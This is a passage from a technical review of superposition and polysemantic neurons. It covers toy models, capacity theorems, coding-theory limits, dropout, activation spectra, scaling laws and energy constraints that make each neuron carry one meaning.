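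$$\sum_i\bigl(1-\|w_i\|^2\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2 .$$

The first sum is the error from representing features weakly or not at all, and the second is interference. Suppose there are two features and only one dimension. Dropping one feature gives a total error of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, makes the first sum 0 but the second 2. Shortening both vectors lowers the total to 1 at best, which is no better than dropping a feature.

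The ReLU removes the interference because it is negative. When only the first feature is present, the readout for the second receives $-1$, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. The error of the shared code falls from 2 to 0.

### Two features in one dimension

The shared code still fails when both features are present. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and is otherwise absent. The two cancel with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error, summed over both features, is $2p^2$. A code that stores the first feature exactly and always reads the second as absent has an expected error of $p$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping the second feature.

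This comparison slightly favors the shared code, because the second code could use a bias to output the missing feature's average, reducing its error to $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475. But the shared code can also use a bias. With the best bias for each code and the shared directions kept at length 1, sharing has the lower error when $p$ is below about 0.38.

Unequal importance makes sharing less attractive. If the features have importance 1 and $I$, sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$ and dropping the less important one costs $p\min(1,I)$, without biases. Sharing is then better when

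$$p<\frac{\min(1,I)}{1+I}.$$

For equally important features the limit is 0.5, but if one is ten times as important as the other, it falls to about 0.09.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off with trained networks, using their continuous feature values. They varied the relative importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each point. The phase diagram has three regions with sharp boundaries. In two of them, where features are common, the dimension represents only the more important feature. In the third, where features are rare, the two features share the dimension in opposite directions. The results are similar with three features in two dimensions, except that two of the features may share one dimension in opposite directions while the third has its own.

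They also calculated the exact loss of a few candidate codes and found that the best candidate changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. These crossings explain the sharp boundaries, but the calculation doesn't prove that no other code is better. Tom McGrath later made an exact calculation for two features in a model without biases and found another region, where both features are common and important. In that region both can point the same way, so the network stores roughly their sum.

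### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the trained networks arranged them in regular shapes. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

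The shapes differ in how much interference the ReLU can remove. In a triangle, each pair of directions overlaps by $-\tfrac12$, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is exact when only one feature is present. If all three are present equally, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. In a pentagon, each direction also has a positive overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours, which the ReLU would let through. The network can remove this overlap with a negative bias. For example, a bias of $-0.45$ and directions 20% longer give exact answers for a single feature at full strength, but the same feature at half strength reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

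How often features occur together also affects the shape. Networks tended to store features at right angles if they always occur together, and in opposite directions if they never do, which is mostly true of "in French" and "in German". A change in one feature's frequency can also change the shape suddenly. When one of five features in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped to two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature.

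Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and specific to their model. Training often stopped at worse arrangements, so they trained each small network several times and kept the best result.

### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated dimensions as a budget. They defined the capacity of a feature as

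$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. Capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with $w_i$, and they set it to 0 for a dropped feature. In an opposite pair of equal length, each feature has capacity $1/(1+1)=\tfrac12$. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name "dimensionality", and found that the features of their trained networks clustered at particular values, including $\tfrac12$ for pairs, $\tfrac23$ for triangles, $\tfrac34$ for tetrahedra and $\tfrac25$ for pentagons.

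Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities always satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i\le m .$$

They also proved that a layer reaches this limit only if its features fall into mutually perpendicular groups, with the directions in each group spread evenly over the dimensions they share. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derived this structure from the eigenvalues of $WW^{\top}$ and used it to classify the shapes in the toy model. These theorems describe a layer that uses its whole budget. Researchers have observed, but not proved, that training brings toy networks to this point.

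The capacity budget implies a condition that determines which features share dimensions. Suppose that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that every division of the budget can be achieved by some set of directions. A feature's marginal gain is the fall in loss per extra unit of capacity. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so all features with a fraction of a dimension must have the same marginal gain. A feature has a whole dimension if its marginal gain is at or above this common level when $C_i=1$. It has none if its marginal gain is at or below that level when $C_i=0$.

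If the first part of a dimension given to a feature reduces the loss more than the last part, it is better to spread capacity over several features, giving some only a fraction of a dimension. If the last part reduces the loss more, the best division gives some features a whole dimension each and the others none.

### A threshold for sharing

Scherlis and colleagues could calculate the gain exactly in a model that computes a sum of squares. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $y=\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network squares $m$ weighted sums of the features and adds them up, which gives $\|Wf\|^2$ plus a bias. Its expected squared error is

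$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\bigl(\|w_i\|^2-v_i\bigr)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2,\qquad \kappa=\mathbb{E}[f_i^4].$$

The number $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally extreme. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. As $\kappa$ grows, getting each feature's own contribution right matters more, relative to interference. With the best lengths for the directions, the marginal gain is

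$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}=2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^{2}.$$

When $\kappa$ is above 3, the denominator grows with $C_i$, so the gain shrinks as a feature's capacity increases, and it is best for features of similar importance to share dimensions. When $\kappa$ is below 3, the gain grows with capacity, and the $m$ most important features get one dimension each.

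Sparser features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and its value when present is uniform between $-a$ and $a$, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p=0.05$ the kurtosis is 36, and the first small fraction of a dimension is worth about 300 times as much as the last.

The formulas can be applied to three features in two dimensions, where two features have importance 1 and the importance of the third varies.

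| Chance that a feature is present | Kurtosis | Third feature dropped below | Third feature has its own dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.06 | 1.89 |

At a kurtosis of 3, the third feature jumps from nothing to a whole dimension as its importance passes 1. When features are sparse, it gets a fraction of a dimension over a wide range of importance.

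The threshold of 3 is proved only for the best solution of this one model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with other nonlinearities, including the ReLU, they found the same general pattern but different boundaries. The geometry differed more, since their quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, whereas the networks of Elhage and colleagues often form many small groups.

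Neither model determines what individual neurons respond to. In both, the loss depends only on the lengths and overlaps of the feature directions, and rotating the hidden layer changes neither. Two features with opposite directions could lie along one neuron's axis, so that this neuron represents both, or they could be spread over every neuron in the layer. The size of the groups does limit how few features each neuron can represent. With small groups, some rotation leaves each neuron with only a few features, but with one large group, every rotation mixes many. A shortage of dimensions therefore explains why features overlap, but something else must determine the rotation.

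### How many features can a layer hold?

A layer can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, but the number of features that can be recovered at once depends on the decoder and on which combinations of features it must handle. The table gives the widths that theorems guarantee are enough for recovery, ignoring constants, when $k$ of the $d$ features are present.

| Decoder | Must succeed on | Sufficient width |
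|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear map | Every combination | $k^2\log d$ |
| Linear map with bias and ReLU | Every combination of yes-or-no features | $k^2\log d$ |
| Linear map with bias and ReLU | Nearly all random combinations of yes-or-no features | $k\log d$ |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | $k\log(d/k)$ |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved the result for linear maps in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features disturb any reading by at most $\varepsilon$. The largest overlap among $d$ random directions in $m$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{\log d/m}$, so a width of about $k^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. They also proved that no choice of directions allows a much smaller width. For a fixed error, the width must be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, even if the decoder reads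 along different directions from those that store the features.

Doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many features as long as few are active at once.

Sparse optimisation needs less width because it solves for all the features together. Among all the feature values that would produce the observed $h$, it finds those with the smallest sum of absolute values, much like the inference step of sparse coding. For suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers every combination of $k$ features exactly. But the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of a network can't do.

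Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't help in the worst case. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the linear reading would too. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU made a large difference. That decoder still failed when both features were present, and its average error was small only because that combination was rare.

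*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives theorems for both cases with the tied ReLU readout. Suppose 50 features have directions in 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by exactly $\pm\tfrac17$. With suitable biases, the readout correctly identifies which features are present in every combination of up to three. For four, no choice of biases works for every combination, because the overlaps can all add in the same direction, but the paper gives an example with six features present that the readout gets right. In a random combination of $k$ features, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the total interference grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to $k$ for typical inputs and to $k^2$ for the worst ones.

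Trained networks follow the typical case, since training minimises average error. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were present on average. Although all features were equally common and important, in narrow networks they split into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with directions of almost zero length. Even these narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, the second group shrank until every feature had a direction.

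The width at which this happens reflects the same trade-off as in the two-feature case. Dropping a feature raises the loss by an amount proportional to $p$. Storing it alongside all the others raises the loss by an amount proportional to $p^2(d/m)\log(1/p)$, because the others interfere with it. The two amounts are comparable when $m$ is about $k\log(d/k)$, where $k=pd$ is now the average number of features present. This calculation is approximate because it treats interference as random noise, but it matched the results from the trained networks. When some features were more common than others, the networks stored the common ones first and had to be wider to store every feature.

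### Storing features is easier than computing with them

The toy model only has to reproduce its input, while the layers of a language model also compute new features from old ones. A layer with $m$ neurons directly computes only $m$ nonlinear functions of its input, however many features that input contains.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit compared storing yes-or-no features with computing them, in work that Shi and colleagues review. Storing $d'$ features, with a fixed number present at once, takes a width of order $\log d'$. Suppose instead that a network must compute $d'$ features, each true when two particular inputs are both present, and that its weights must be able to encode any ordering of these outputs. Specifying the ordering takes about $d'\log d'$ bits. A fixed number of $m\times m$ weight matrices with a few bits per weight holds about $m^2$ bits, so $m$ must be at least of order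 $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$. Increasing $d'$ a thousandfold therefore adds a fixed amount to the width needed for storage but multiplies the width needed for computation by more than 30.

The limiting resource in this proof is the number of weights. The bound applies to a design that must be able to learn any task in the family, so a network for one task may need fewer weights. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound, using neurons that serve many outputs. But this doesn't show that training would find such networks, and a dispute over one small network shows how hard that is to establish.

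Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution computes 50 of these ReLUs exactly, with one neuron each, and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error than that solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solutions depended less on sparsity than superposition should, but couldn't determine whether this was true.

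Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and added them directly to its output. This made the task equivalent to producing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$, where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also returned to the error of the obvious solution after further training without the mixing. Shi and colleagues note that these are single training runs without error bars, but the two tests agree.

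In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2, starting at 2.5, had this effect.

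The exponent could matter because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. The squares of a hundred errors of size 0.1 add up to 1, the same as the square of a single error of size 1. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.01, while the fourth power of the single error is still 1.

The network trained on the fourth-power loss represents each input with a pattern of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the patterns of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto the neurons of another, the largest output was always the one for the second input. The network's outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much an active input affects the outputs for inactive ones. The obvious solution's fourth-power loss is about 28 times as high as this network's.

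Which inputs share a neuron seems close to arbitrary. Artificial patterns of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, worked about as well as the learned patterns when both used the same simplified weights. This fits the observation that the features of a polysemantic neuron are often unrelated.

Here the ReLU acts on the neurons, so the result bears directly on what each neuron represents. The width, inputs and target functions were the same in both cases. Training with squared error produced neurons with one meaning each, but the network ignored half the inputs, while training with the fourth power of the error produced neurons with about eleven meanings each. A shortage of neurons was therefore not enough to produce polysemantic ones. Squared error does not always prevent sharing either, since the networks of Elhage and colleagues share dimensions under it when they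 only have to store features. Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token, so we can't infer directly from either exponent how they will behave.

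## Does information theory predict how tightly networks pack features?

A network that has too few dimensions will share them among sparse features, but we can't determine from the toy model alone how far the sharing could go. Information theory provides a limit, which is the smallest width that could carry the features under any code. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculated this limit and compared it with trained networks in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, the most direct attempt to apply coding theory to polysemantic neurons.

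### The narrowest possible layer

The calculation compares the information in the features with the information that a layer can hold. Suppose that each of $d$ independent features is present with probability $p$, and that its value takes $B$ bits to specify when it is present. Specifying whether the feature is present takes $H(p)$ bits on average, where $H$ is the function in Barlow's capacity formula. Specifying its value takes another $B$ bits, but only a fraction $p$ of the time. The features therefore carry $d\,[H(p)+pB]$ bits in total. If each of the $m$ neurons can also hold $B$ bits, the smallest sufficient number of dimensions per feature is

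$$\frac{m}{d}=p+\frac{H(p)}{B}.$$

Marshall and Kirchner write this limit in terms of the sparsity $S=1-p$. Computers usually store an activation with 16 or 32 bits, which makes the second term small, so the limit is roughly $1-S$. For features present on 5% of inputs, the full formula with $B=32$ gives 0.059 dimensions per feature, or about 17 features per dimension.

Marshall and Kirchner tested their formula on existing data from a toy network with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features. Elhage and colleagues had measured the network's dimensions per feature by dividing its number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. That sum is roughly the number of features represented, since a represented feature has a direction of length about 1. The measured ratio falls as the features become sparser, and Marshall and Kirchner found that their formula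 fits this decline well.

The main exceptions are two plateaus, at 1 and at ½, which Elhage and colleagues called "sticky". At ½, the features form opposite pairs, and the network keeps this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Marshall and Kirchner describe the plateaus as robust but suboptimal codes. For example, when each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the two-dimensional network described earlier stored two opposite pairs. That is half a dimension per feature, although the formula allows as little as 0.22. Pairs are hard to improve on because the ReLU handles their overlaps better than those in a pentagon. The formula doesn't account for the ReLU or interference, so it can't predict where a network will plateau.

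The agreement elsewhere is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula assumes perfect recovery by a decoder of any complexity, but the toy network has a very simple decoder and is allowed to make errors. A feature counts as represented if its vector is long enough, even if the network recovers it badly. With 400 features of length 1 in 30 dimensions, the measured ratio can't fall below 30/400, or 0.075, but the formula predicts lower values once features are present on less than about 6% of inputs.

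The approximation $1-S$ leaves out the cost of identifying which features are present, which matters in the larger toy networks of Guo and colleagues. With 10,000 features and 50 present on average, the full formula allows a width of 64 at 32 bits per neuron. The width at which trained networks represent every feature instead grows as $k\log(d/k)$ times a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary. Here $k\log(d/k)$ is 265, and the logarithm comes from the identification cost. The full formula includes this cost in $H(p)$ but divides it by $B$, which is valid only if each neuron delivers 32 usable bits. Interference acts as noise in a trained network and probably leaves each neuron with far fewer.

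So the formula uses one assumption about precision to explain a trend in results that were already public, rather than predicting the trend before the networks were trained.

Marshall and Kirchner also argue that a nearly optimal code would be hard to interpret. Their example is a network that takes a prime $q$, a number $g$ and an exponent $x$, and outputs $g^x$ modulo $q$. For suitable $g$, the output determines $x$, but finding $x$ from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a fast method on an ordinary computer. The example shows that some compact codes are hard to decode, but the difficulty comes from the function, because a network that represented the same output with one digit per neuron would be just as hard to invert.

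### What noise does to the best code

A code with no redundancy loses information whenever a neuron fails. Marshall and Kirchner studied this with dropout, which sets a random fraction $D$ of a layer's neurons to zero on each pass. If the layers can't correct the errors, each one loses a fraction $D$ of the remaining capacity, so a network with original capacity $C$ and $N$ dropout layers keeps only $C(1-D)^N$. With error correction, it can keep $C(1-D)$ at any depth.

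| Dropout layers, at $D=0.2$ | Capacity left without error correction | With error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 80% |

The proof treats dropout as an erasure channel, a standard model in which some symbols go missing at known positions. If neurons never use the value zero for a message, then a zero marks a neuron that dropout has removed. Reserving zero barely reduces how much a neuron can encode if it has many possible values. The channel's capacity is the fraction of symbols that get through, $1-D$. By Shannon's coding theorem, a message sent at slightly less than this rate can be recovered almost perfectly if the code spreads it over enough neurons. Each layer can then recover the message and encode it again, so the capacity loss from dropout doesn't compound across layers.

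Marshall and Kirchner tested this by training a very deep network to preserve its input through dropout, then estimating how much information about the input each layer still held. Unlike in a network without this training, the information did not decay exponentially. Here the theory came before the experiment, which could have contradicted it. The result confirms that networks can learn to correct errors, but not that they reach the limit of $1-D$.

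Redundancy doesn't by itself make neurons polysemantic. Suppose a layer must carry two features, French and dogs, and must keep both if any one neuron fails. It could use two neurons for French and two for dogs, each with one meaning. It could also save a neuron by using one for French, one for dogs and one for the sum of the two, since any two of these determine both features. The sum neuron is polysemantic. Noise therefore favours polysemantic neurons when neurons are also scarce, but a layer with neurons to spare can keep copies instead.

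### The spectrum of activity

Redundancy in a layer affects the spectrum of its activations, which is the list of their covariance matrix's eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few directions hold nearly all the variance, the spectrum falls steeply and the code is redundant. If the variance is equal in all directions, as after Atick's whitening, the spectrum is flat and the layer uses its full capacity. Real spectra often lie in between and roughly follow a power law, in which the $k$-th largest variance is proportional to $k^{-a}$.

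A steeper spectrum reduces capacity. The $k$-th direction's standard deviation is $k^{-a/2}$ times that of the first, so at a fixed precision it carries $\tfrac a2\log_2 k$ fewer bits than the first. For 1,000 neurons and $a=1$, the average loss is about 4.3 bits per neuron. Marshall and Kirchner's formula gives twice this loss because it mistakenly uses the variance instead of the standard deviation.

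They measured the spectrum in an image autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs. The exponent $a$ was slightly above 1 in the first layers, below 1 in the middle and above 1 again at the end. In the language model GPT-2 XL, it was below 1 in every layer. Training the autoencoder with more dropout generally made the spectrum steeper, and in the later layers the spectrum developed a sharp drop after the leading directions. An error-correcting code would produce such a drop because it uses only some of the available directions. The theory correctly predicted the direction of this change, but it doesn't predict the value of $a$ for a given amount of noise. The measured values of $a$ come from fitting a power law to only the 10th through 50th directions, and a power law describes the last layers poorly.

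Carsen Stringer and colleagues measured the same spectrum in the visual cortex of mice in 2019. Marshall and Kirchner report that $a$ is just above 1 in mice and macaques, but about 0.7 in zebrafish, which have much smaller brains. The value 1 matters because the sum $1+2^{-a}+3^{-a}+\dots$ is finite only when $a$ exceeds 1. When the decay is slower, the many fine-grained directions together hold so much variance that a small change in the stimulus can cause a large change in the response. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that large animals balance capacity against robustness in this way, and that large artificial networks might come to do the same.

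To test for the difference in smoothness, they showed the autoencoder a moving dot and projected its activations onto random directions. The paths were jumpy in early layers and smoother in later ones, with the change near $a=1$. Their derivation doesn't quite support this use of the threshold, because it gives the size of the projections, whereas smoothness depends on how fast they change. The total is also finite in any finite network, so there need not be a sudden change at $a=1$.

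The comparison with the mouse is suggestive at best, because a spectrum depends on the inputs as well as the code, and GPT-2 processed text while the mice viewed pictures. The spectrum of natural images has an exponent of about 1, so the exponent in the autoencoder's first layers may come from the images.

### Counting effective features

In a real network, the true features are unknown, so nobody can compare their number with the width directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate it with a sparse autoencoder in four steps:

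1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. Add up the activity of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share $q_i$.
3. Calculate the number of effective features, $F=\exp\bigl(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\bigr)$.
4. Divide $F$ by the number of neurons. They call a ratio above 1 superposition.

Four latents with equal shares give $F=4$. If one has a share of 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because latents that are rarely or weakly active contribute less to $F$.

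$F$ is better understood as an index of diversity than as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. Bereska and colleagues interpret it the second way, which would make any ratio above 1 a lossy compression, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Four features that vary independently need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, even if one is far more active than the rest, so 2.6 neurons would not be enough. Shannon's theorem concerns the bits needed to specify which of several symbols occurred, not shares of activity. $F$ works reasonably well as an index of diversity. In 100 toy networks, the estimate from the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with the index calculated from the true feature directions. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured with identical settings.

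With this measure, they found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. This can be reconciled with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that noise discourages monosemantic neurons. If each feature occupies more neurons to survive dropout, the layer has room for fewer features, so neurons can become more polysemantic even as superposition decreases.

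The rate formula also implies that features present on every input cannot be compressed, since $m/d=1$ when $p=1$. Small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences fit this pattern. As Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the ratio of effective features to neurons rose towards 1 but no higher, and then performance collapsed. This result agrees with coding theory, but they did not derive it in advance. They had expected to produce different degrees of superposition, and afterwards attributed the failure to a lack of feature sparsity.

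Adversarial training is a more demanding test because it can be checked against a published prediction. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the network err. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that attackers can exploit interference between features. If so, training on adversarial examples should always reduce superposition.

Adversarial training did not always change the number of effective features in the same direction. In networks that classified images of digits or clothing into two classes, it raised the number, up to double. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many, but the late gains disappeared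 when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds defensive features when it has spare capacity and prunes them otherwise. This fits the coding argument, in which redundancy reduces the number of features that fit only when capacity is limited. But the account gives no way to calculate when a network has spare capacity, so it can't predict whether a new network will add or remove features. It also doesn't explain some results, including cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. Adversarial results also depend on the measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions, divided by the number of dimensions. This measure changes even if the directions only shrink, so its values aren't directly comparable with $F$.

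### Interference and the size of language models

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that superposition explains part of this pattern. If a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, geometry sets a minimum average interference between them that is inversely proportional to the model's width.

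The minimum follows from a short argument about the matrix of dot products between $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $d^2/m$, which happens when the nonzero ones are all equal. The squares of the matrix entries have the same total. Removing the $d$ diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining $d(d-1)$ gives

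$$\text{average of }\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2\;\ge\;\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}\;\approx\;\frac1m\qquad\text{when } d\gg m.$$

The squared error from interference is proportional to these squared overlaps, so doubling the width should halve the error. How often each feature occurs should mostly change the constant factor, not the exponent on width.

Liu and colleagues tested this in toy networks with 10,240 features and widths $m$ from 8 to 1,024. They kept superposition strong by adding a training term that pushed every direction towards length 1. For three very different distributions of feature frequency, the loss fell as $m$ to the power $-1.01$, $-1.0$ and $-0.89$. With weak superposition, the loss came mainly from dropped features and depended heavily on the frequencies. Even with strong superposition, the loss fell faster than $1/m$ when a few features were much more common than the rest. In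 that case it followed a rule that Liu and colleagues found empirically.

Networks too narrow to give every feature a direction are another exception. Guo and colleagues found that their loss comes mostly from dropped features and depends only weakly on width, whereas the loss of wider networks falls as $1/m$. The push towards length 1 hides this exception because it stops narrow networks from dropping features.

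For real models, Liu and colleagues used four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured their losses on four collections of text. They fitted

$$L=\frac{c}{m^{a}}+L_0,$$

with one $c$ and one $a$ for all models, but a separate $L_0$ for each combination of family and text. Sixteen of the 18 fitted numbers are therefore offsets. The fitted exponent was $0.91\pm0.04$, and they inferred $0.88\pm0.06$ from published results on another family, Chinchilla.

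Liu and colleagues made three modelling choices to connect this exponent to superposition. First, they treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature and looked only at the final matrix, which turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token. Second, to relate overlaps to cross-entropy, they assumed that this vector points exactly along the direction of the correct token and that the overlaps are small. The part of the loss that depends on width is then proportional to the squared overlaps. Third, they used the single term $c/m^a$ to represent everything that improves with size, although the wider models in these families are generally also deeper.

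The overlaps in the final matrices fell roughly as $1/m$, but random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. An untrained matrix would pass the same test, so the result doesn't show that training packed the tokens efficiently. The exponent is better evidence, because the value 1 came from geometry and the fit could have given a different value. The fitted value was close to 1, but slightly more than two standard errors below it. The models were already public, so this tested a theoretical value on existing data.

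In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) gave width and depth separate terms, $c_m/m$ and $c_\ell/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers. They fixed both exponents at 1, so the fits test whether the data are compatible with these exponents but don't estimate them. For Pythia, they had to estimate three numbers from only six models, and they call that evidence less conclusive. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth and fit well. In a further family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the two terms can't be told apart. The same problem affects the original exponent. If depth and width grow together and both contribute, we can't tell how much of a total that falls as $1/m$ is caused by interference.

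Other theories also predict power laws. Many derive them from the frequencies of features or skills in the data, and some derive a $1/m$ loss from many units averaging out their independent errors. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the final matrix, so the match doesn't identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. A critical width would be a more distinctive sign of superposition than a smooth power law. Guo and colleagues cite work by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model and found that, below a critical width, the loss levelled off at a value set by the dropped features.

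### Compactness does not determine what a neuron means

If a network matched the optimal rate exactly, the rate would set a lower limit on how many features the average neuron responds to. Every feature must involve at least one neuron, so at 17 features per dimension, the average neuron must respond to at least 17 features. The rate sets no upper limit, because rotating the layer can change how many features each neuron responds to without changing the rate. For example, if 60 features were stored as opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, each neuron could respond to just two features or, after a suitable rotation, all 60.

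The other measurements can't distinguish these two layers either. A rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix or the overlaps between directions. It also doesn't change $F$ if we rotate the sparse autoencoder to match. The rate formula treats all features alike, so it can't predict whether a feature for French would share a neuron with one for dogs or one for German.

Marshall and Kirchner collected some evidence about individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. A larger language model described what activated each neuron, another model used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and the neuron's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores for single neurons were fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through the network and then rose again. Random projections of the same layers showed the opposite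 pattern. If only compactness mattered, neuron axes would have no reason to score higher than random directions in some layers and lower in others. Explaining that difference requires a cost or constraint that changes when the layer is rotated.

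## When does saving energy give each neuron one meaning?

A penalty on squared activity doesn't by itself favor one rotation of a layer over another, but it can if activity must also be nonnegative. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, James Whittington and colleagues combined the penalty with this constraint and proved that, in a simple model, the code that uses the least energy is modular, meaning that each neuron depends on at most one source.

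In their model, a layer encodes several independent sources, such as an animal's position and its distance from an object. Each source $s_j$ has mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-a$ and $a$. The activity of neuron $n$ is a weighted sum of the sources plus a baseline:

$$h_n=\sum_j M_{nj}\,s_j+b_n .$$

Energy is the average of $\sum_n h_n^2$, where $h_n$ is the activity of neuron $n$ and can never be negative. The total variance of the neurons must equal a fixed number $C$, so the layer can't save energy by setting all activity to zero.

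### Why a mixed neuron needs a higher baseline

Suppose two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are each spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. If each has its own neuron with a weight of 1, both neurons need a baseline of 1 to keep their activity from going negative, and their squared baselines add up to $1+1=2$. A single neuron that responds to $s_1+s_2$ needs a baseline of 2, because both sources can be at $-1$ together, so its squared baseline is 4.

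The varying part of the activity uses $\tfrac23$ of a unit of energy whether the neurons are separate or mixed, because the variance of a sum of uncorrelated sources is the sum of their variances. In total, the separate neurons use 2.67 units of energy and the mixed neuron uses 4.67, or 75% more.

For a whole layer, the lowest value of neuron $n$'s weighted sum is $-a\sum_j|M_{nj}|$, so that is how far the baseline has to lift it. Adding the variances and squared baselines gives

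$$\mathbb{E}\sum_n h_n^2=\Bigl(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)C+a^2\sum_n\sum_{j\neq l}|M_{nj}|\,|M_{nl}| .$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two sources, so the codes with the least energy are exactly the modular ones. Using more neurons does not itself add energy.

A second theorem replaces the fixed variance with a more natural requirement, that a linear readout rebuild the network's input exactly from its neurons. The input is a mixture of the sources, $x=Ds$. The sum of the squared readout weights is fixed, since otherwise the network could keep saving energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights to compensate. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and equally long, minimizing energy again requires one source per neuron, even though the network receives only mixtures. Random mixtures nearly meet this condition when $x$ has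 many more entries than there are sources.

### Removing one constraint at a time

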